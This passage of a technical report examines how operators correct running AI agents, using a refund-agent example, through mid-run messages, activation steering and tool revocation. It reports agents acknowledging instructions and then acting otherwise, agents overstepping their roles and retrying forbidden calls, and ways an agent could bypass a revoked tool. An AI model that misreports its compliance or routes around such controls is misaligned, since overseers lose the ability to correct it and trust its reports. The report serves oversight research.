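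Wu and colleagues then added a few sentences in the model's own voice, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." This solved the problem on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. A new user message did slightly worse than adding these sentences, but better than an update without them.

The model had not verified anything. Some distrust is healthy in an agent that reads web pages and e-mails, because an attacker could write the same reassuring sentence. Sending corrections through a channel that outsiders can't write to, such as the "developer" role in Codex, would be safer than making the text more persuasive.

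These tests used single-turn mathematics and programming problems, with no tools and one interruption each. The main tests used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Wu and colleagues could not test closed models in the same way because those models' interfaces don't let users insert text during reasoning. The failures may well occur in agents too, but the study can't show how often.

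### Changing the request during a task

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested user messages in longer runs. Six models worked on 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map or managing an online shop. In each task, a later message added a detail missing from the user's first request, corrected an error in it or removed a condition that was too restrictive. To time the message, Zou and colleagues first ran the agent on the original request. They then replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue.

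The table gives the share of tasks completed with the message and, in brackets, without it. The percentages follow from the study's task counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
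| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The messages clearly helped, most of all when they corrected an error. But even the best model failed nearly half the tasks. It's hard to say how many of these failures the interruptions caused, because no agent received the complete request from the start. Opus might have failed many of these tasks anyway. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

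Most of the adaptation happened within ten actions of the message. With an added detail, Opus had completed about 50% of tasks after ten actions and 55% after 30. An operator who sees no change within ten actions therefore has little reason to keep waiting.

The message usually led the agent to write more but take about the same number of actions. In the addition tests, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, while output grew by between 38 tokens for Qwen3 and 1,699 for Haiku, about 44% more than without the message. Retractions shortened the runs, from 20 actions to 12 for Opus. The increases were much larger in the four tasks that Sonnet completed without an added detail but failed with it, where the agent took nearly 22 extra actions and used about 8,600 extra tokens on average.

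In another test, the user sent up to three messages. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no message to 42% with three, while Mistral's rose from 3% to 14%. Every message contained new information that the task required, so these results don't show that repeating a message helps.

Zou and colleagues also varied the timing and concluded that strong models do better with late messages and weaker ones with early messages. The evidence for this is shaky. Opus improved from 47% when the message came at 20% of the path to 57% when it came at 80%, but Sonnet fell from 47% to 42%. Haiku and DeepSeek have identical figures at three of the four positions, down to the result for each website, and so do Qwen3 and Mistral at the fourth. Some of these rows must be copying errors.

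### Correcting the agent as it goes

A single message may not be enough for a long task. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses a failed run, gives the agent guidance for the next attempt and checks whether the agent follows it. The researchers tested it on 261 retail, airline and banking customer-service tasks from tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, uses tools and has to follow company rules.

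AgentTether only observes during the first run. If that run fails, the system links its steps by the data they share, looks for unusual ones and has a second model identify the cause. In one banking task, the agent had to deposit a $25 cheque before closing an account. It left out the amount, so the deposit failed, and it repeated the same faulty call. The guidance for the next run describes such a mistake in general terms, without revealing the exact values.

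During the rerun, AgentTether works in three steps: check, decide and inject. It checks after a tool has run, before the result reaches the agent, and after the agent has written a text reply, before the harness accepts it. It looks for four problems:

- The agent has called the same tool again with identical arguments.
- The agent's action has drifted too far in meaning from the task and the guidance. The limit is strictest for destructive actions and loosest for lookups, and a second model confirms high-risk cases.
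- The agent has not taken an action the guidance called for, or has attempted a destructive one that nobody expected.
- The agent has made some progress, or is about to submit its work, and part of the guidance is still outstanding.

AgentTether then intervenes only if one of the checks has produced a signal and either guidance or a record from earlier attempts supports the correction. A cooldown spaces out interventions, removes duplicate reminders and limits how often the system can send the agent back after a text reply. AgentTether chooses the least disruptive correction available and stops intervening once the agent has taken all the expected corrective actions.

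The system injects a correction after a tool call by appending it to the tool's result. After a text reply, it adds the correction as an artificial user message and makes the agent continue. Neither method would have stopped call 23, because the first takes effect after the tool has run and the second applies only to text replies.

With Qwen3.7-max as the agent, 123 of the 261 first runs failed. Each method then had up to three further attempts:

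| Method | All failed tasks | Banking only |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 53 of 123 (43%) | 22 of 83 (27%) |
| Guidance at the start of each rerun | 74 of 123 (60%) | 39 of 83 (47%) |
| Guidance and intervention during the rerun | 85 of 123 (69%) | 49 of 83 (59%) |

The difference between the last two rows is the effect of intervening during the run, which is 12.05 percentage points on Banking. With intervention, the agent solved 13 Banking tasks that it failed with guidance alone, and failed three that it had solved with guidance alone, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.021). The net gain was one task in retail and none in airline. On Banking with GPT-5.4, which followed the initial guidance better, intervention added only 4.65 points.

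In the three losses, AgentTether intervened 29.3 times per task, compared with 11.3 times in the 13 cases it rescued. Many of the interventions were warnings about an action the agent had to take, and Zhao and colleagues think the agent kept making new plans instead of taking it. We can't tell from three cases whether the warnings caused the losses, since a run that is already going badly will also trigger more warnings.

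The test conditions were also easier than those in a real shop. The benchmark identified which runs had failed, and a simulated bank can be reset before a retry. A shop often learns of a wrong refund from a customer's complaint, and it would need to roll back the error or compensate for it before trying again.

### How long an instruction lasts

Zhao and colleagues also measured how long agents follow guidance they receive only once. They took 173 reruns without intervention and extracted the concrete instructions from each opening message, such as a tool to avoid or an action to take. They then checked the agent's tool calls in order until one broke an instruction. Just after the message, 99% of the reruns still complied. The share was 71% by step 5 and fell below 50% at step 13, though on Banking it did so by step 8.

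The figures don't quite support their explanation that the guidance slips out of the model's effective attention as the context grows. The measure counts a rerun as non-compliant for good after its first violation, so the curve would fall even if the agent were no more likely to violate the guidance at step 12 than at step 2. Fading attention should make the risk of a first violation rise, but that risk works out at roughly 6% to 8% per step up to step 5 and about 4% per step from there to step 13. Perhaps the runs most likely to ignore the guidance did so early.

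Agents can also return to an instruction after breaking it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function a coding agent wrote, though the decline was uneven. After their first omission, the agents still complied 55% of the time, which is a reason to try a reminder before giving up on the run.

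### When the agent agrees and carries on

The hard case is an agent that acknowledges a correction but then behaves much as before. Zou and colleagues describe an agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the new starting point but leaves the old one in the map's "From" field, so it reports times for the wrong route.

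Shin measured such gaps by comparing what models promised with the log of their tool calls. In the main test, the task was to read 50 files one at a time. In all ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to do this but read the files in a batch. When nine people read only the text of various sessions, their majority verdict missed all 15 compliant ones. A program that read the log was right at least 95% of the time.

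Shin also offers a mathematical proof that nobody can reliably detect the gap from text alone. That goes too far as a practical conclusion, because the proof shows only that text can't reveal the part of an agent's behaviour that is unrelated to the text, not how large that part is. It is still sound advice to judge whether an agent has complied by its actions.

Before sending the message, the operator should decide which action it is meant to change. *OPRD* (2026) describes a similar rule in a method for training coding agents with reminders. The method keeps a reminder only if its trigger is visible during the run and a program can verify the next action it calls for. "Be more careful with refunds" fails this test, while "Look up the account on the order before the next refund" passes because a program can check the log for the lookup.

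Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, distinguish between whether a reminder was justified, whether the unwanted behaviour stopped and whether the agent did something useful instead. For example, an agent that stops issuing refunds and starts rereading the same order has stopped the unwanted behaviour without doing anything useful. In 1,350 runs on programming tasks, including unassisted runs for comparison, agents made a substantive correction after 61.6% to 90.9% of justified reminders about longer unproductive stretches. Short reminders had the highest overall rate. Yet agents fixed about as many bugs with reminders as without them, so a real change in behaviour does not necessarily improve the result.

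Some of those corrections would also have happened without a reminder. In a small pilot study by Yang and colleagues, one unassisted model repeated an identical call three times in all and moved on by itself each time. The effect of a message is therefore

P(intended action | message) − P(intended action | no message)

The shop could estimate this by replaying the run from call 20 in a test system with a dummy payment tool. Suppose the agent looks up the account in 18 of 20 runs with the message and in 12 of 20 without it. The compliance rate is 90%, but the message has added only 30 percentage points. With so few runs, the true effect could be from about 5 to 55 points. The shop could also divide the actual change by the intended change to compare messages across tasks.

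### When to repeat a message

A reminder is most useful when the agent followed the instruction for a while before drifting and its next mistake will be easy to repair. The Banking results fit this description. Timing also matters. Shen and colleagues' trained steering agent writes each note for the next action only, so the advice doesn't have time to become outdated. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a separate memory agent that reviews the run at fixed intervals and can send a reminder or do nothing.

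It is often better not to send the agent a reminder. In one of Yang and colleagues' pilot runs, a testing program was missing. An unassisted agent installed it, while the agent that received reminders first tried to write replacement code and returned to the installation only after more failures. Yang and colleagues also waited for three identical calls instead of two before stepping in, to give the agent a chance to correct itself.

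Repeating an instruction helps less if the agent consistently ignores it. Suppose one message fails in ten runs out of 100. If those failures were random, a second message would reduce them to about one, but if the model never follows that kind of instruction, all ten would remain. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) used scripts to check agents' submitted code and found a sharp split between instructions that agents followed consistently and those they almost never followed.

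Rewording the message once may be worthwhile. In Shin's main test, none of the six models read the files individually by default. In a separate test, a single correction fixed all 30 sessions. When the instruction explicitly forbade batch reading, Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time, but GPT-4o never did. If there is no change in the log after a clear second message, a third is unlikely to be worth the wait.

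The operator needs a limit outside the model when even one violation would be too many. At a 4% risk per step, there is an even chance of at least one violation over the 17 calls that follow call 23. An outside limit is also needed if an attacker may be influencing the model, or if the intervention window is too short for the model to read and respond. When Shin removed the tools that allowed batch reading, compliance with the one-at-a-time instruction rose from 0% to 74.7%. Removing a tool prevents the agent from using that shortcut, but the remaining failures show that it doesn't guarantee the agent will follow the intended procedure.

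For refunds, the shop should therefore rely on the account check in the dispatcher. When the check refuses a refund, the refusal message should name the record the agent needs to look up. If the agent ignores the message, the shop loses some time but no money.

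## Changing the model's internal state: activation steering

Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes while it generates text, which makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. Unlike a prompt override, which fails if the model ignores the new text, it doesn't depend on the model reading anything. The model can't mistake the change for a suspicious message, but it also gets no explanation, so the method suits simple aims such as "call fewer tools" better than specific instructions such as "refund the account on the order".

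### From two sets of prompts to one vector

A token's activations form a vector of several thousand numbers. The model usually has a few dozen layers, and each one computes a result from the vector and adds it back. Let *h* be the vector for one token at one layer.

Some kinds of behaviour correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in which *h* can move. In 2023, Turner et al. and Zou et al. published early methods for using such directions, and many newer versions still start from two contrasting sets of prompts. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu et al., 2026) uses this approach to control how often a model calls tools.

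They gave the model a few thousand questions along with a list of tools. For each question, they computed the probability that the reply would open with the marker for a tool call. The questions with the highest probabilities formed one group, *H*, and those with the lowest formed another, *L*. They then averaged the activations in each group, always at the last token of the prompt and at the same layer, and took the difference:

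*v* = (average *h* in *H*) − (average *h* in *L*)

Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. While the model runs, the server adds a multiple of this vector at the chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α makes tool calls more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and zero has no effect. The weights don't change, so the operator can switch the steering off at any time.

The effect of steering depends heavily on the choice of layer. In Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the vector did very little before layer 7 and worked best in layers 21 to 24. In the last layers, its effects were large but erratic.

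### A small example

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers without labels. Suppose, though, that the refund agent's state had only two numbers, one for its inclination to call a tool and one for how well it keeps to the required format. Two prompts that lead to tool calls give the states (3, 4) and (5, 4), which average (4, 4). Two that lead to plain text give (0, 3) and (2, 3), which average (1, 3). The steering vector is

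*v* = (4, 4) − (1, 3) = (3, 1)

The second number of *v* isn't zero, because the two pairs of prompts happened to differ in format too.

Just before call 23, the agent's state is (4, 3). Suppose the chance of a call is 1 / (1 + e^(2 − *h*₁)), where *h*₁ is the first number, and the text becomes incoherent when the second number drops below zero.

| α | New state | Chance of a call | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
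| 0 | (4, 3) | 88% | Usable |
| −1 | (1, 2) | 27% | Usable |
| −2 | (−2, 1) | 1.8% | Usable |
| −4 | (−8, −1) | 0.005% | Garbled |

Going from −2 to −4 removes less than two percentage points of risk and ruins every reply.

Strong steering breaks real models in similar ways. At α = +3, Qwen3-4B began to produce malformed tool calls, and two other models in the study by Chen and colleagues called tools that didn't exist when steered strongly towards tool use. Stronger steering can also weaken the intended effect, so an operator in a hurry shouldn't simply choose the highest strength available. At layer 27 of Qwen3-4B, an α of −2 cut the probability of opening a tool call by a factor of about 110,000, while −4 cut it by a factor of only about 50.

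### Removing a direction, and steering only when needed

A variant that Arditi and colleagues applied to refusals in 2024 removes the direction from the state altogether:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v̂*)*v̂*

Here *v̂* is *v* scaled to a length of one, and *h* · *v̂* measures how far the state extends along it. In the example, removing *v* from (4, 3) gives (−0.5, 1.5) and reduces the chance of a call from 88% to 8%. Removing *v* from (−2, 1) gives the same state but raises the chance from 1.8% to 8%.

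Removal sets the amount of *v* to zero, which is an increase if the model's normal amount is negative. When Chen and colleagues removed the tool-call direction, the share of questions that led to a tool call rose from 5% to 11% in Qwen3-4B and from 37% to 90% in Gemma 4. An operator who expected removal to reduce tool calls could make an overactive agent much worse.

Steering can also harm a run that was going well. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) tested several ways of steering agents and found that each one lowered the scores of successful runs when applied at a random step. The average drop was up to 0.14 with one model and 0.32 with another.

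Conditional steering tries to avoid this by acting only when a detector fires. Lee and colleagues introduced an early version in 2024. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, use a gradual one to stop agents in a team from doing each other's jobs:

*h*′ = *h* + α*pv*

The detector uses the current activations to estimate the probability *p* that the agent is overstepping its role. With α = −2, for example, the state would shift by 0.1 times *v* when *p* is 0.05 and by 1.8 times *v* when *p* is 0.9. The detector is a weighted sum followed by a logistic function, so it needs little enough computation to run at every token. It resembles the fast path of a two-stage trigger, but no second stage checks its estimate.

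Other papers use detectors for different problems. *ASA* (2026) uses one to decide when to steer a model towards or away from a tool call. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) steers a screen-operating agent towards ending the task when its instructions turn out to be impossible to follow.

### How fast it acts

The addition itself takes almost no time. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), adding a vector of *n* numbers takes about 2*n* operations, compared with 24*n*² for the layer's other work on the same token, excluding attention. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the addition takes about 1/49,000 as many operations as that other work.

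The software around the addition can be much slower. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) measured about 10 milliseconds per token without steering and 15 with it, and the gap widened when the server handled several requests at once. Better software can probably reduce this delay. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) builds steering into vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and reports speeds 10.8 to 22.3 times those of earlier steering frameworks.

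Once the operator has decided to intervene, steering can take effect at the next token, within tens of milliseconds, while a message has to wait for the harness's next request. But the tool-call vector needs to be applied early, because the model commits to a call with the call's first token. If the refund call is 50 tokens long and each token takes 15 milliseconds, the model takes 750 milliseconds to write it, but steering that arrives at token 20 is probably too late to prevent the call.

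Steering also doesn't change how the model processed earlier tokens. For each token it has processed, the server stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which the model uses when processing later tokens. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes how the server reuses these numbers instead of recomputing them. If the shop starts steering after call 20, steering affects the new tokens, but the model still uses the stored keys and values from the 20 unsteered calls, including those for any plan it wrote during them. The server could reprocess the whole context with the vector added, but that would lose much of the speed.

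Tokens generated during steering leave altered keys and values in the cache, so some influence can remain after the operator switches the vector off. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* uses this effect by changing the cached keys and values once, after which the model runs at nearly normal speed.

### Who can do it

An operator who rents a model through a text interface can't steer it, and steering isn't always possible for operators who run an open-weight model themselves. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) is a plug-in built because the standard vLLM package doesn't let operators change most internal states. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes another way to access internal states, which requires turning off one of vLLM's speed optimisations.

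On a shared server, the vector also has to be applied only to the refund agent's requests. vLLM stacks the activations for the tokens of all current requests into one large table. If the operator adds the vector to the whole table, the model becomes less likely to call tools for every user. The server has to track which rows belong to which request and apply a separate vector and strength to each, with no vector for most requests.

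### Turning tool calls up or down

Chen and colleagues tested their tool-call vector on five open-weight models with up to about 30 billion parameters. The models answered 600 questions with access to a search engine, a calculator and a Python tool. Without steering, they called a tool on 7% to 83% of the questions. At α = −2, the rate was 0% for all five. At α = +2, it was 100% for four models and 82% for Qwen3-4B.

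The extra calls were often useful. On obscure factual questions, Qwen3-4B answered 29% correctly without searching and 56% when steered to make about 1.1 searches per question. The vector also worked on six tools that hadn't been used to build it, including e-mail, where it cut the probability of starting a call by a factor of several billion.

However, these were separate questions rather than long tasks, so although the tools returned real results, the model had no history of 22 earlier calls. For models that reason before they answer, the method worked only when the researchers bypassed the reasoning.

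Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, tested steering in conditions closer to those of a running agent. They built their vector from pairs of programming requests that differ only in whether they use "write", which leads to a tool call, or "discuss", which leads to text. They then subtracted the vector at decision points in conversations from tau²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark used to test AgentTether. For Qwen3-8B, these conversations were 5,000 to 16,000 tokens long, with 16 to 43 tools available.

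Subtracting the vector from Qwen3-8B's activations suppressed every call in single requests to search the web, query a database or send an e-mail, but only 36.7% of calls in the longer conversations. Some of the difference may arise because the researchers adjusted the steering strength to each type of single request but not to the conversations. In the other six models, subtracting the vector suppressed between 61.3% and 97.0% of calls. Random vectors of the same length suppressed at most 17.3%, so the vector's direction mattered.

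This test still examined one decision at a time. It measured whether the most likely first token changed, which could make suppression look more reliable than it is. A model that starts with a sentence of text may call a tool later in the same reply, and a server that samples tokens can choose a less likely first token.

When steering suppresses a tool call, the agent writes text instead of waiting. In the usual loop, a reply without a tool call ends the run, so steering against all tool calls may stop the agent, though untidily. For example, its last message might tell the customer that the refund is on its way when the agent never issued it.

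### Choosing a different tool

The tool-call vector affects both the refund tool and the order lookup. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change which tool the model picks. They averaged the activations for two or three requests per tool and used the difference between two tools' averages as the steering vector.

In eight models, steering switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs drawn from 15 made-up tools. Random vectors switched the call in at most three pairs. The steering success rate was 47% to 77% with tools from an airline benchmark and 23% to 37% with a collection of real interfaces.

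Most of these tests steered only the first token of the call. This can't turn "get_weather" into "get_news", because both names start the same way. A shop with tools called "refund_order" and "refund_status" might have the same problem. Steering also never switched between sending an e-mail and sending a message, whose vectors were nearly parallel. With 150 tools instead of 15, the success rate fell to 20–25% in three models.

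A more basic problem with call 23 is that the agent has chosen the right tool but the wrong account, and steering can't correct the account number. Wu and colleagues tried to control the value of a parameter and failed. Steering might still make the agent look up the order instead of issuing the refund.

Vectors that change how often a model calls tools are largely separate from vectors that change which tool it calls. When Chen and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B to call tools more often, it still used search for 100% of its calls on factual questions and the calculator for 99% of its calls on arithmetic. An operator may therefore need one vector to discourage calls and another to redirect the remaining calls.

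A third direction, which represents whether the model needs a tool, may be of little use for preventing tool calls. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from the activations whether the model needed a tool and whether it would call one. In the late layers, just before the reply, the two classifiers' directions were almost at right angles, so a vector for "no tool needed" might leave the calls unchanged. The researchers didn't steer the models, but their result suggests building the vector from cases that differ in whether the model calls a tool.

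Wu and colleagues tested steering only on single requests and state that it remains untested inside agent loops. Their vectors may also help flag wrong tool calls. Calls were more likely to be wrong when the activations were about equally close to two tools' averages. This signal ranked a wrong call as riskier than a correct one 61% to 78% of the time, and computing it took less than a tenth of a millisecond. It is too unreliable for blocking refunds but fast enough for choosing which ones to review.

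### Steering over several steps

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), who also reported the tool-call rates, steered models through a short loop of reasoning and tool use. They made the model begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". When a heading was about to appear, the software repeated that one step of generation with an added vector that favoured "Reasoning" over the tool. They did not steer anything between the headings.

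The table shows average tool calls per question and percentage accuracy, before and after steering. The maths questions often need no tool, while the time questions are about recent facts.

| Model | Maths: calls | Maths: accuracy | Time: calls | Time: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3 → 11.8 | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0 → 48.3 | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56 → 45 |
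| Mistral-Nemo | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0 → 43.5 | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59 → 47 |
| Mistral-Small | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0 → 65.4 | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62 → 49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5 → 63.2 | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63 → 49 |

The study attributes the larger losses on time questions to missing searches. Missing searches can't explain all of the losses, because Mistral-Nemo searched as often as before and still lost 12 points. The vector probably also damaged the answers in some other way. The runs were short, averaging fewer than four tool calls even without steering.

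Yang and colleagues steered teams of software-writing agents for whole runs. The share of tasks where at least one agent overstepped its role fell from 42.67% to 7.75% in one system and from 25.33% to 7.83% in another. The tasks also finished 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. This is the best evidence here that steering can help throughout a long run, though an agent still overstepped its role in about one task in 13, and a reviewer agent editing code is a less serious error than an agent sending a refund to a stranger.

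Steering has also helped recover runs that had already failed. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), an operator watched a navigation agent in the real world and switched on steering when it took a wrong turn or got stuck in a loop. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, so about 59% of the failed runs recovered. This figure is uncertain because there were only about 40 trials, and some of these runs might have recovered on another attempt without steering.

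Steering has worked less well on agents that reason before acting. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) added a steering vector to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, just before the model chose an action. The model switched to the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector. Replacing the entire state of those tokens with one from another run worked in 20.8% of cases, while changing the written reasoning had strong effects. Perhaps the choice has already been made by that point in the reasoning, and the model can recover it from the text. Much of the success with tool-call vectors came from models with reasoning skipped or switched off, so it may not carry over to agents that write long plans.

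Steering can also change a model's activations without restoring its behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long coding sessions in which the model drifted away from its usual manner. Steering moved Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards their normal region, but its behaviour didn't recover. Anyone monitoring only the activations would have wrongly concluded that the steering had worked.

### What else changes

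A vector made for one behaviour usually affects others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this for 67 behaviours in three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They built a vector for each behaviour and kept the roughly 50 per model that reliably changed their target behaviour. They then steered at five strengths, within a range that left the text intact, and had another model score each reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

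Steering had a statistically significant side effect in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median side effect changed the score by a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points, but the strongest tenth in the two larger models changed it by more than 0.75 points. Much of the change followed one pattern, in which the model became either wordier and more active or terser and more passive.

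A common way to look for side effects is to check whether two vectors point in similar directions, but similarity explained at most 23% of the coupling between different kinds of behaviour. It can't do much better because the similarity of *A* to *B* equals that of *B* to *A*, while the effects of steering towards each can have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs.

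Ong and colleagues instead forecast side effects by estimating how the steering vector affects a later layer. They use ordinary, unsteered text to learn a map of how a change at the steered layer tends to appear four or five layers later. At that later layer, they also train a detector for each kind of behaviour. They then pass the steering vector through the map and check whether it would raise or lower a detector's reading. They estimate the size of a side effect separately because it depends mostly on the behaviour affected.

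The forecast gets the direction right in 68% to 78% of the cases it flags as major. This is better than chance and makes the forecast a reasonable way to decide what to test first, but it is still wrong about a quarter of the time. The study also measured only single replies, so it doesn't show how a change affects later steps in a long run. In a 40-call run, for example, a slightly more passive agent might skip a lookup at call 24 and then act without that information at call 30.

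### Steering or a sentence in the prompt?

A prompt is easier to write and needs no access to the model's internals, so steering should have some other advantage to justify its use. *AxBench* (2025) compared methods for making a model's text reflect a given concept. Simple baselines, including plain prompting, outperformed sparse autoencoders, a popular technique that splits activations into many separate features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later brought sparse autoencoders close to the performance of a fine-tuned model on the same benchmark by choosing and labelling the features more carefully. The earlier result therefore partly reflected how people used the technique.

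*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that a prompt affects some tokens much more than others, a pattern that ordinary steering methods don't reproduce. Its method learns a separate steering strength for each token. This method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and for adopting personas, but prompting was still better for complex instructions.

How well steering works also depends on the kind of change. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.8 for personality traits, while prompting it scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. A vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it is a poor way to supply facts.

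On this evidence, an operator who wants the refund agent to be more cautious could reasonably try steering, while one who wants it to use the account on order 4417 should write a message. The two also work together. Chen and colleagues got slightly better answers from steering plus a prompt that encouraged searching (58%) than from steering alone (56%). In the software teams, prompts with examples of good and bad conduct reduced the share of tasks with overstepping to 25.92%, while steering reduced it to 7.75%. Operators would most like to know whether a message or a vector is better at preventing a particular tool call in the middle of a run, but none of these studies compares the two for that purpose.

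### Forty chances to make the same call

Suppose the shop has forbidden refunds for the rest of the day, and the agent hasn't taken this in. Steering makes each attempt less likely, but the refund tool still works. As with false alarms, the risk adds up over a run. If steering suppresses a share *s* of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* gets through is

1 − *s*ᵏ

The table applies three of Gong and colleagues' suppression rates to a run with 40 steps. In the first column of results, the agent has a 1% chance of attempting a refund at each step. In the second, it is certain to attempt one at five of the steps, and in the third, at all 40.

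| Share suppressed | 1% chance at each step | Five attempts | 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 36.7% (Qwen3-8B) | 22% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 75.0% (Mistral-Small) | 10% | 76% | Almost 100% |
| 97.0% (Qwen3-14B) | 1.2% | 14% | 70% |

Steering is quite helpful against a rare slip but nearly useless against an agent that keeps trying. Even with the best vector in the table, a persistent agent gets through in seven runs out of ten. But a vector that works at one step is likely to work at similar steps, so some runs may be entirely safe while steering has almost no chance of working in others.

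Even if Chen and colleagues saw no calls on 600 questions, the true rate could be as high as 0.5%, which would give an 18% chance of at least one forbidden call over 40 attempts.

Increasing the steering strength may suppress more calls partly by causing general damage to the model. When Gong and colleagues used 1.5 times the normal strength on a set of indirect requests, their vector suppressed 88.5% to 100% of calls, depending on the model, but random vectors of the same size also suppressed 5% to 74%. An agent damaged enough to stop issuing refunds may also fail to record the ones it has already issued.

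Steering may still be useful as a first response. It acts within a token or two and can weaken a tendency before it leads the agent to make a tool call. It also leaves the context unchanged, so the server can keep its cached computation. A company that hosts the model but doesn't control the shop's dispatcher could use steering too, although cutting off the reply would be more certain to work.

The case for steering is weaker for the shop itself. If the dispatcher can refuse every refund in a few milliseconds, steering adds little protection and has side effects that are hard to predict. It also leaves no trace in the conversation, so someone investigating the run later would need a separate log of the vector, layer and strength. Steering makes the most sense during the short time it takes to withdraw the refund tool. The shop should then switch it off so the agent can do the rest of its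 work normally.

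## Taking away what the agent can do: tool revocation

Tool revocation withdraws an agent's ability or permission to use a tool while the run continues. It is stronger than a message or a steering vector because it doesn't depend on how the model responds. People use the term for three different acts. In the refund case, the shop can remove the refund tool from the list given to the model, refuse refund calls at the dispatcher, or cancel the key at the payment provider.

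### Three ways to take away the refund tool

| Act | What it stops | When it takes effect | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the tool from the model's list | The offer of the tool in later requests | At the harness's next request to the model | A call the model is already writing, a call it copies from the history, another tool that does the same thing |
| Refusing the call at the dispatcher or a gateway | Every later call that passes through that point | At the next call, within milliseconds | Calls already sent, programs that reach the provider another way |
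| Cancelling the credential at the outside service | Every later use of that credential, by any program | When the service next checks it, which may be at once or an hour later | Work the service has already accepted, other credentials |

Removing a tool from the list changes only what the model reads. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish the tools an agent can call from the actions it may take, and the removal affects only the former. Any earlier refund calls are still in the context, so the model may write another in the same form, and if the dispatcher runs it, the removal has no effect. The agent may also have a shell tool that can send the same request to the payment provider.

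The dispatcher can refuse these calls only if they pass through it. A sub-agent with its own harness, or a script the agent started earlier, may bypass it. Cancelling the key blocks calls from both if they use that key, but it also blocks calls from every other program that uses it, which is a good reason to give each agent its own key.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that combines the first two acts and gives coding agents access for one subgoal at a time. In one example, an agent editing one file finds it needs to change a second. PORTICO checks the request against rules set before the run and creates handles, temporary references that work only for that file and the permitted actions. When the tests pass, PORTICO closes the grant. The model's next list omits the handles, and the monitor refuses any call that still uses one.

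PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a closed grant, while a system that made the same grants but never closed them allowed all ten. This is expected, and because some of the traces were scripted, it doesn't show how often agents try to reuse closed grants. A comparison between hiding options and only refusing them is more informative, though it covered just four episodes. Neither method let a forbidden action through, but the agent made 84 blocked proposals when it could see every option and 67 when it couldn't. This suggests that the main benefit of removing a tool from the list is that the agent wastes fewer calls on it.

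### What a changed tool list costs

The tool list usually comes near the beginning of the context, so if it changes, the server can't reuse its stored keys and values for anything that follows.

Suppose the refund agent's context has grown to 30,000 tokens by call 23, and the server can read 10,000 new tokens a second. Removing the refund tool then delays the next reply by about three seconds, which is also the usual gap between two calls. Putting the tool back later adds at least as long a delay. Changing the tool list ten times could add half a minute to a two-minute run.

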